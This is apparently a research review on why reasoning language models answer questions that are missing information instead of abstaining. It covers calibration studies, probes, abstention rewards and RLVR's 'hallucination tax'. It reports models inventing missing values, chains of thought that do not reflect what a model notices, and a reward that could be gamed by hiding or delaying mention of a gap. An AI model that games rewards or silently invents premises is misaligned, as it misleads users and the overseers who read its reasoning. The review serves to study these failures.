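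Another option is to ask a model to verify its own answer, which has had mixed results in small models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7B Qwen model that answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about. On school science questions, its error rate was 36.9% when confidence was measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens, and 27.1% when it was measured by self-checking. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and using the answer's total probability did better, at 37.5%.

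A claim that reasoning improves or damages a model's confidence means little unless it specifies the measure, because the same model can get better by one measure and worse by another on the same questions.

### More thinking about questions the model gets wrong

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models often gave more than 85% even when they were wrong. The study had no non-reasoning models for comparison, so it can't show whether reasoning caused this overconfidence.

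For Claude and o3-mini, the researchers also varied the reasoning effort. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The abstract's statement that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" makes this easy to miss. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning helped. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more.

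Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. That confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This selection leaves out every case in which thinking corrected a mistake, so the result doesn't apply to reasoning in general. It is still informative about questions that reasoning cannot solve, such as the dog's dose.

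When a fresh copy of the model read the chain of thought and looked for flaws in it, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude.

Later experiments have not found a consistent effect of effort:

- **Estimating statistics.** Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 population statistics, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, and effort had no significant overall effect on this.
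- **Forecasting.** *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more effort generally improved the calibration of models' forecast intervals, though GPT-5.1 gained very little.
- **Predicting experts' confidence.** Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger thinking budgets. The task was to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from their own reports, so it tested knowledge of the scientists' judgments and not the model's judgment of its own answers.

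Voicing more doubt does not necessarily mean better judgment either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers seven model families. Models trained to think acknowledged uncertainty in 25–85% of responses, compared with 4–28% for the others, but the two groups had about the same confidence calibration.

Models also rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small open models, and each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. The models stated high confidence in wrong answers too. Developers can train models to state better-calibrated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) does this separately for the confidence a model states before reasoning and the confidence it states afterward.

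### Having the signal and not using it

Even a well-calibrated model may not abstain when it should. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to state their confidence before trying a problem and again after answering it. Both ratings predicted whether the answer was right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer on the problems they were less sure about.

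The researchers then built a controller that used these confidence figures to decide whether to accept an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or make it try again. After they fitted the controller's rule to 100 separate problems, accuracy on 1,859 benchmark questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with no change to the model's weights. Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts, but choosing the best of four attempts on every question reached only 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much per question. The confidence figures were evidently useful, and the model had not been making full use of them on its own.

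This experiment was about trying again rather than abstaining, but the same gap could exist for abstaining. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on medical questions that forced it to choose an option. Its confidence was lower when information was missing. A doctor who saw only the chosen option wouldn't know that the model was less confident.

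Hobor and colleagues provide a rare measure of how often models decline to answer unprompted. Some responses contained no usable estimate, mostly because the model declined to give one or asked for clarification. From low to high reasoning effort, the share of these responses fell in all three GPT-5 models and from 21.5% to 0% in Gemini 3 Pro. It rose in Gemini 3 Flash and barely changed in the three Claude models. The statistics the models were asked to estimate did exist, so declining less often could be an improvement, and some of the unusable responses may have been formatting failures. Effort had no significant effect on how often the models' intervals contained the true value, so abstention changed without a matching change in calibration.

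### Doubt about an answer and doubt about a question

Differences in what the model was uncertain about explain most of the disagreement between these studies. Thinking longer about an AIME problem makes the answer more likely to be right, so confidence should rise and abstention should fall. But more thinking cannot make any figure for the dog's dose more likely to be right, so growing more confident would do harm there. Nearly all the questions that Yoon and colleagues and Jurayj and colleagues used were answerable, so we cannot infer from their results how confidence behaves when a condition is missing.

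Stated confidence also leaves out the reason for doubt. A model might give 30% because it half remembers the dosing rule or because it doesn't know the dog's weight. The owner needs to know which, because the weight is the only thing she can supply. Agreement among samples can fail to reveal that the weight is missing, since a model that assumes a 10 kg dog every time will answer 50 mg in all ten samples.

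*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of reasoning length on questions without a settled answer. These included one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, such as which of two patients with identical clinical profiles should get the only ventilator. Seven models were prompted to use no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or any number of steps. Across 7,875 responses, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26), with no such drop on control questions that had definite answers. Bogdan registered the prediction and analysis in advance, which makes the result more credible.

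The effect was clear in the more capable open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment used only 45 questions, including the controls, and a dilemma about a ventilator differs from a sum with a missing number because no single extra fact would settle the dilemma. But the result is in the same direction as the fall in recall that Kirichenko and colleagues found when they raised the reasoning limit, and this experiment didn't cut the models' reasoning short.

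The favourable studies refute the broad claim that reasoning makes models worse at judging their own answers, but they don't contradict the losses in AbstentionBench. Both sets of results include comparisons with the same non-reasoning model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning model s1.1 abstained far less often than it did on unanswerable questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen had a lower calibration error on TriviaQA (0.042, compared with 0.129). Those are different reasoning models, but both results could hold for a single one, because a model can learn which of its trivia answers are likely to be right without learning to ask for information that a question leaves out, such as a dog's weight.

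## Do models notice that something is missing, and why do they carry on?

Reasoning models often notice that a condition is missing, but then assume a value and answer anyway. In other cases, their reasoning never mentions the gap. Estimates of how often they notice range from about half the time to nearly always, depending mostly on what researchers count as noticing. Telling a model to check for missing information before it starts makes it abstain far more often, which suggests many failures come from a learned habit of finishing with an answer.

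### The price of Kyle's book

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 for the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50. The question doesn't mention a discount. If the discount is a fraction *d*, the original price is 19.50 / (1 − *d*), and nothing in the question determines *d*.

R1 began its reasoning by writing that a book from last year might be on sale, then wrote that the question gave no discount percentage. Soon afterwards it wrote that the problem might be incomplete, which would make the price "impossible to determine". This conclusion was right, and R1 could have stopped there.

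Instead, it tried to guess what the user meant. It considered whether the standard discount was 25%, whether an earlier question had given the rate, and whether this was a trick question and Kyle had paid the original price. The model reread the question, wrote an equation, tried a 20% discount as an example and got stuck again because it had no rate. Another 24 paragraphs later, it was considering whether the price included sales tax. It finally assumed a 25% discount and answered $26, since 75% of $26 is $19.50.

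GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got the same question. It explained that the answer depended on the discount and offered to calculate the price if the user supplied the rate.

R1's final answer did mention the assumed discount, so a careful reader could tell it was a guess. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of response from silent hallucination, in which a model makes up the value without saying so. The paper counts both as failures but penalises the silent kind more. Asking Kyle for the discount, or giving the formula with *d* left in it, would score higher.

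The original problem, from GSM8K, gives a discount of 25%, and its answer is $26. R1 may have used 25% because the problem was in its training data or because shops often offer that discount. We can't tell which from its written reasoning.

### Longer responses to questions with a missing premise

Fan and colleagues built four sets of questions, each lacking a premise that the answer depends on:

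| Source | Questions | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated formulas | 50 | Leave a variable undefined | The value of ln(*a* + *b*) |
| SVAMP, elementary word problems | 300 | Attach the question from a different problem | A story about cookies, then a question about pencils |
| GSM8K | 582 | Delete one number | Kyle's book |
| MATH, competition problems | 58 | Delete one necessary premise by hand | How many of 360 students take physics |

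They gave the models no system prompt and no hint that information might be missing. These are results for seven of the 12 models on the GSM8K questions:

| Model | Tokens, premise missing | Tokens, original question | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 219 | 246 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 202 | 212 | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131 | 148 | 53.8% |
| o1 | 838 | 348 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 1,516 | 384 | 23.7% |
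| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2,302 | 519 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less than usual. Most of the reasoning models also abstained less. The exception was o1, whose responses more than doubled in length but which had the highest recall of any model tested, so a model can reason at length without inventing an answer.

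Much of the extra text consisted of new guesses. R1 used "alternatively" about ten times as often as on the original questions, and likewise for "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" combined. In one of the stranger traces, s1.1 had to evaluate ((γ)) + Ξ, which has no defined value. It counted the letters in "gamma", looked up positions in the Greek alphabet and considered the programming language APL. It eventually answered 63, because the two letters stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals.

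The formula set makes some models look worse than they are. The judge was told to count any formula with variables as an answer, so a model that replied "ln(*a* + *b*)" would fail even though it had invented nothing. This could explain part of R1's 6% recall on that set.

On the competition problems, where finding what is missing can take substantial mathematical work, o1 abstained on 30.8% and o1-mini on 25.0%, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each abstained on 15.4%. Gemma and R1 went against this pattern, abstaining on 38.5% and 3.8% respectively. The set is small, but the results offer some support for the idea that reasoning helps when the gap is hard to see.

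Later tests found a smaller difference in length. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking averaged 2,839 tokens on unanswerable questions and 2,659 on answerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found almost no difference for Qwen3-14B on hard mathematics problems, but on easy word problems the model wrote 46% more when the question was unanswerable. Models may already write so much about a hard solvable problem that a missing condition adds little.

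### How early does the doubt appear?

To find out when models first suspected a gap, Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and had GPT-4o check each paragraph for doubt about an unstated condition. The table shows the results for three of the models on the GSM8K questions.

| Model | Traces containing doubt | Average position of first doubt | Average number of paragraphs | Abstention recall |
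|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 | 24.6% |
| s1.1 | 100% | 1.6 | 80 | 16.0% |

On average, R1 expressed doubt in its second paragraph and then wrote roughly 50 more. Tsvilodub and colleagues got a similar result by judging individual sentences. The models they tested needed at most about 25% of the chain of thought to identify the missing information.

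Both methods probably place the first doubt too early, because they take the first positive result from a long series of imperfect judgments. Tsvilodub and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 87% on more than 700 hand-labelled sentences. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, its first false alarm would come around the eighth sentence on average, even in a trace that never mentioned a gap. Fan and colleagues ran their judge three times because they found it unstable.

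Gu and colleagues used a stricter test than Fan and colleagues and found that models noticed the problem less often. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B explicitly recognised in its reasoning that a condition was missing or ambiguous on 45.3% of unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-30B did so on 52.9%. The two studies used different questions, but much of the gap is probably because Fan and colleagues also counted reasoning that only raised the possibility that something was missing.

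### How people handle the same questions

Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to know whether people also spend extra effort on unanswerable questions. They recruited 126 people online and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person got six of 24 questions, half of them mathematical and half common sense. Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

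People recognised both answerable and unanswerable questions at rates well above chance, though they did better on the answerable ones. They took about 3% less time on the unanswerable questions, with a 95% interval from 17% less to 15% more. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people spend similar effort on both, whereas models waste tokens on questions they should decline.

The contrast is modest, though. Before further training, the four reasoning models selected for it averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. That difference of about 20% is only a little more than the 15% slowdown at the top of the human interval. Response times also include typing, which has no close equivalent in a count of reasoning tokens. The models also abstained less accurately than people did, which is better evidence against them.

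When people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they often supplied the missing information from their own circumstances. For instance, someone might answer a question about who the prime minister is by naming the leader of the country they live in. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has.

### Signs of the gap inside the model

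*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* looks for signs that a model recognizes a problem can't be answered, both in its text and in its internal activity. The researchers tested five models on SUM, a set of competition-style mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. The prompt told models not to introduce assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information.

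The failures took two forms. In a "hallucinated answer", the model made up a missing detail, such as a shipping charge, and used it to solve the problem. In "cognitive fixation", it kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens without answering. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable test questions, made up an answer to 28% and ran out of tokens on 55%. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54%, made up an answer to 18% and ran out of tokens on 28%. Running out of tokens wastes money but doesn't mislead anyone, so a model with a low abstention rate may invent answers less often than that rate suggests.

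The researchers then went back to the failed traces, interrupted them at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one or more of these points. When asked why the question was unanswerable, it usually gave the right reason. But asking why reveals that something is wrong with the question, and interrupting a trace many times gives the model many chances to abstain.

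More direct evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It calculates

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*)

where *x* is a list of numbers produced by one layer of the model, *θ* is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They averaged the probability over all the tokens written so far.

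The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. They also worked on UMWP, a different set of word problems, where their AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97. So longer reasoning seems to add information about whether a question has an answer, even when the model doesn't abstain.

The probe shows that the information is available inside the model. It doesn't show that the model has reached a firm conclusion and ignored it, so it doesn't establish that the models err knowingly, as the title puts it. A model's activations also reflect the text it has already written, and a trace full of remarks about missing information should be easy to classify.

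### Interrupting the model when the probe finds a gap

The researchers used the probe to decide when to intervene. It checks the model at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts a message saying that there are signs of missing information. The message forbids assumptions and orders the model to stop and say "I don't know" if any step depends on something unstated. The system can also end the reasoning early. Here are the results on SUM before and after the intervention:

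| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 5,088 → 2,419 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 4,878 → 2,247 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 3,820 → 2,621 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 4,411 → 2,912 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 3,713 → 2,311 |

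The models abstained far more often and lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy on answerable questions. But they did not always abstain for the right reason. Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the unanswerable questions but correctly explained the problem on only 69%.

Most of the benefit came from the message, and cutting the reasoning short is not enough on its own to make a model abstain. When the researchers ended the reasoning early without the message, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made up answers to 35% of the unanswerable questions, up from 25% before the intervention, and Qwen3-8B went from 17% to 30%. Many traces that would have run out of tokens ended in an invented answer instead.

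The message also gives the model a strong hint, so the gains don't show that the model already believed the question was unanswerable. Inserting the same message into every trace would help show how much of the benefit comes from the probe.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and found no benefit. Recall was 79.2% with the probe and 79.4% without it, and the probe-based method abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions. Their prompt already included an instruction to stop and abstain as soon as the model found a gap. The method may mainly help models that otherwise rarely abstain.

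### A reward for stopping once the gap is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues' own remedy is to train models to stop sooner. Their reward, called SURE (sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. The trace has *n* sentences, and *k* is the first one that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 of a 40-sentence trace and then abstains, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 instead, the reward rises to about 0.92.

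A model could also get a higher reward by delaying its first mention of the gap. The researchers checked for this and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

Among wrong answers, the reward also favours those that never mention the missing information, because the penalty is zero if the judge finds no mention of it. A model that answers an unanswerable question without mentioning the gap gets 0.5, while one that mentions it in sentence 10 of 40 and then answers gets only 0.125. Correct abstentions still score at least as high as any of these answers, so the incentive may not matter much in practice, but anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning should check for it.

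Four reasoning models abstained more often after training with SURE. The abstract reports an average abstention gain of 14.7%, while the main text reports an increase of 0.175 in recall, or 17.5 percentage points. Chains of thought became 44% shorter on average, falling to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and 689 on answerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward that penalised every token beyond a minimum length cut the chains of thought to about 250 tokens but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

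The reward for accuracy alone raised recall while barely shortening the traces, so shorter reasoning does not explain the gain in abstention. On AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, recall rose from 69% to 85% with that reward but only to 77% with SURE. The long traces seem more likely to result from the failure to abstain than to cause it. SURE's main advantage is that it makes models cheaper to run with little loss of accuracy.

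### Giving up on an attempt partway through

A different approach leaves the model's training alone and decides from outside when to end its reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, assign a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one and *r*⊥ to abstaining. At each token, the system estimates

*V*ₜ = probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far

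and stops as soon as *V*ₜ falls below *r*⊥. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3, perhaps because a person can then take over. An attempt that starts with a 60% chance of success should continue. If a wrong turn lowers its chance to 20%, stopping is worth 0.3 and continuing is worth only 0.2.

With exact estimates of *V*ₜ, this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing, because it only replaces continuations with something worth more. It also does at least as well as deciding before the model starts. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed later point, because some attempts recover after a bad stretch.

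In practice the researchers estimate *V*ₜ with a small neural network that reads the model's activations. They tested the rule on two ordinary models that write out their steps, and it helped most on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. Phi-3-mini answered 16% of these correctly when it had to answer everything. When the system abstained on 90% of them, accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. Out of every 100 problems, the system would then get about 6 right and 4 wrong, instead of 16 right and 84 wrong.

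All these problems had answers, so the results don't show how the rule would handle the questions about Kyle's book or the dog's dose. An ideal estimator would stop the model quickly on either one. But an estimator trained on solvable problems has learned to recognise reasoning that usually leads to a right answer, and it may not distinguish that reasoning from a correct calculation based on an assumed discount or weight.

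### Why do models carry on?

There are at least three possible reasons why a model carries on when a question cannot be answered. It may not know that anything is missing. It may know but fail to commit to that conclusion. Or training may have made it so unlikely to end without an answer that it keeps going whatever it has found. This effect of training could also be why a model that knows something is missing fails to commit.

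Gu and colleagues' experiment helps to distinguish between them because it measures noticing and abstaining separately. They tested each model as it was, then with a prompt telling it to check, before reasoning, that it had all the necessary information. They also trained versions with a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must first write down whether the question is answerable and stop immediately if it isn't. The first three columns of figures divide up the responses to unanswerable questions, assuming that a model noticed the gap whenever it abstained. A manual check of 200 abstentions found no exceptions.

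| Model and method | Abstained | Noticed but did not abstain | Did not notice | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% | 91.8% |
| with the checking prompt | 52.7% | 3.8% | 43.5% | 89.1% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 0.2% | 11.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 97.5% |
| with the checking prompt | 65.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 94.0% |
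| with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 0.5% | 27.1% | 93.4% |

Without help, 60–67% of the failures occur because the models don't notice that something is missing. It is also common for them to notice the gap but not abstain, and the prompt almost eliminates these cases. The prompt also makes models notice more gaps, and it causes little unnecessary caution, since both models still answered about 99% of the answerable questions.

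Prompting a model to look for missing information would help little if the model couldn't detect it. The large effect of the prompt therefore suggests that much of the problem comes from how the model interprets its task. Given a mathematics question and no other instructions, it produces an answer because nearly every such question in its training called for one.

With Judge-Then-Solve, models almost always abstain when they notice that something is missing, but the format requires this, since a model that writes "unanswerable" must stop. Training Qwen3 this way raised recall by less than 7 points over the prompt and did not make the model notice missing information more often. It also increased the share of answerable questions that the model declined from about 1% to 5%. The prompt is the better choice for Qwen3, but not for the smaller model, where training raised recall from 53% to 89%.

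Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025), in *DNR Bench*, also found that instructions had large effects. On 50 unanswerable questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, telling models to abstain when necessary raised the success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking from 12% to 82%, and that of R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 6% to 62%. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 42% to 98%, so reasoning models aren't the only ones that tend to answer such questions. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 20%, partly because of the token limit. With no limit, R1 did better than GPT-4o once it had the instructions, averaged over all five categories of question in the test.

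Allowing a model to abstain isn't always enough to make it do so. The prompt in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also allowed "I don't know", but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on only 37% of the SUM problems. Those problems were harder than most in the other tests, and the instruction to work step by step came before the option to abstain. Asking the model to check first whether a problem can be answered may matter, because once it has started solving, it has more partial results to build on.

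Two training experiments suggest why models carry on. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning only on solvable problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. That score gives credit for asking about the missing premise, giving a conditional answer or abstaining.

Fan and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas was enough to pass on the habit. The trained model wrote much longer responses to GSM8K questions, especially when a premise was missing, and abstained less. R1 had abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all the examples showed a model answering a question it should have declined. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of long reasoning from the effect of copying those answers.

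### What the written reasoning may leave out

Most of this evidence depends on what models write, and a chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), researchers could recover a model's answer before it had written most of its chain of thought. If R1 had remembered $26 from the original problem, its dozens of paragraphs about discounts and taxes might have had little effect on its answer. But forcing models to answer that early failed on nearly half of the problems whose answers could be recovered, so the later text may still be useful.

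What models say about missing information can also be unreliable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested two small Gemma 4 models on films, with either the picture or the text removed. With thinking on, the models called 24.1% of the inputs insufficient, but restoring the missing part changed 78.4% of their answers. They usually called the input sufficient even when the missing part would have changed their answer.

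In Gu and colleagues' figures, a model that registers a gap without writing about it counts as not having noticed, so some of those cases could be failures to commit. Running a probe on the traces that never mention a gap would help to show how many. If the probe could still distinguish those questions from answerable ones, the model would have had the information without putting it into words.

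## Why would rewarding correct answers teach a model never to abstain?

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Training with that reward therefore pushes it to answer, however little it knows. The training questions also all have answers, so the model is never rewarded for recognising one that doesn't. In a controlled experiment, this kind of training nearly eliminated abstention on unanswerable questions in four small models. When a tenth of the training questions were replaced with unanswerable ones, three of the four models abstained on most unanswerable questions.

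### What a guess is worth

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random pick among four options has an expected reward of 0.25, and an answer to a competition problem that would be right one time in a hundred has an expected reward of 0.01. The model's confidence therefore makes no difference to the choice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which presents a training method for search agents, says that the standard binary reward "fundamentally fails to supervise the abstention action".

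GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so we need to check whether the incentive to answer remains after that comparison. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a solvable problem, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
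|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | +3.46 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | −2.89 |
| Abstention | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The abstention gets the same penalty as each wrong answer, but an unsure model can control only whether it answers, not whether its answer is correct. The abstention should therefore be compared with all seven responses that gave an answer. Those seven have a total advantage of +0.58, or an average of about +0.08, while the abstention has −0.58. Training makes whatever the seven have in common slightly more likely, including committing to an answer.

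The same holds for any mix of guesses and abstentions. If a share *a* of the responses are abstentions and each guess is right with probability *p*, the average reward is (1 − *a*)*p*. In expectation, a guess then earns *ap* more than the average, and an abstention earns (1 − *a*)*p* less. Training stops favoring guesses only when no abstentions are left or when no guess ever succeeds.

If none of the eight responses is correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. These questions are often beyond the model's ability, so "I don't know" would be the best response, but it earns the same reward as a made-up number. If one guess happens to be right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct answer when there were two, so training reinforces a lucky answer to a hard question especially strongly.

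### Training questions that always have answers

This explains why training favours guesses on solvable problems, but the question about the dog's dose has no answer to put in the key. If a developer added it to the training set, a program that rewards only matches to the key would give 0 to both "50 mg" and "How much does she weigh?", so the group would provide no signal. Adding unanswerable questions therefore achieves nothing unless the reward also counts abstention as correct for them. Developers who use verifiable rewards mostly choose questions with checkable answers, because the method depends on them.

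In a training set like that, any suspicion that a condition is missing is mistaken. The model gets a reward of 0 if it stops to point out the gap, but may get 1 if it rereads the problem and continues. It could learn from this to treat its doubts as misreadings. That would fit DeepSeek-R1's long search for a way around the missing discount on Kyle's book, but nobody has shown directly that training produces this habit.

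Training also penalises only the abstentions that a model produces during training. If the model already answers every mathematics problem, there are none to penalise. This may be why abstention fell by only 1 to 2 points in the RLVR stage of Tülu 3.

### The "hallucination tax"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what training on solvable problems does to abstention on unanswerable ones. They used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, to train four models:

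- Qwen2.5-7B, a base model
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller base model for mathematics
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The training algorithm was PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. The group arithmetic above therefore doesn't carry over exactly, but a guess still has a higher expected reward than an abstention. The larger models could write up to 8,000 tokens per response. Every question came with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

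Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), the set that later researchers used for their probes, contains unanswerable problems that OpenAI's o3-mini made by rewriting solvable ones. The model could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. Its instructions were to try solving each new version, change it again if it succeeded, and avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified". It could decline if a problem didn't suit any of these methods.

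In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The numbers must be 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. The rewritten version leaves out the starting number, so the answer could be 7, or it could be 37 if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model given the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included SUM, the same model wrote that the first number and the count were both unknown, and answered "I don't know".

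Checking the rewrites was difficult because many of the problems come from olympiads. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random rewrites from each model and judged 87% of o3-mini's and 67% of GPT-4o's valid, with modest agreement between the two reviewers (κ = 0.52). So about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may have had an answer or been broken in some other way. One published example says that a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15 and then asks for "the previous angle", which a reader could reasonably take to mean the angle just mentioned, 22.5°.

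The researchers measured abstention on 246 human-verified SUM problems, 600 altered word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware that have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. After the standard training, abstention fell substantially across the models and test sets. On UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 30% to 8%. But the models had seldom abstained before training, averaging no more than about 20% across the three sets. The drop of "more than 80%" in the abstract is relative to those low starting rates, and it left the models almost never abstaining.

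### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Shi and colleagues also trained each model with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems. Answering "I don't know" to a SUM problem earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. On the solvable problems, only a correct answer earned 1, as before. The table compares each model after standard training with the same model after training on the mix. The last column averages results across five sets of answerable problems.

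| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, SUM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average, but the drop varied by benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, while none of the Qwen models lost accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The largest losses, up to 10 points, were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Average accuracy fell further when unanswerable problems made up half of the training set, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

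The 1.5B model hardly learned to abstain on mathematics with the 10% mix, but with 30% its average abstention rate reached about 90%. A likely reason is that a model must occasionally say "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem before the reward can reinforce it. With the 10% mix, about 100 of the 1,024 responses in each training step were to unanswerable problems. If the model abstained on one in a thousand of those, it would be rewarded for abstaining only about once every ten steps. The other models' learning speeds fit this explanation. The two instruction-tuned models often levelled off within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. When Liang and colleagues later used the SUM training problems with GRPO, they first trained their 3B model on written examples of abstention, which should avoid the problem.

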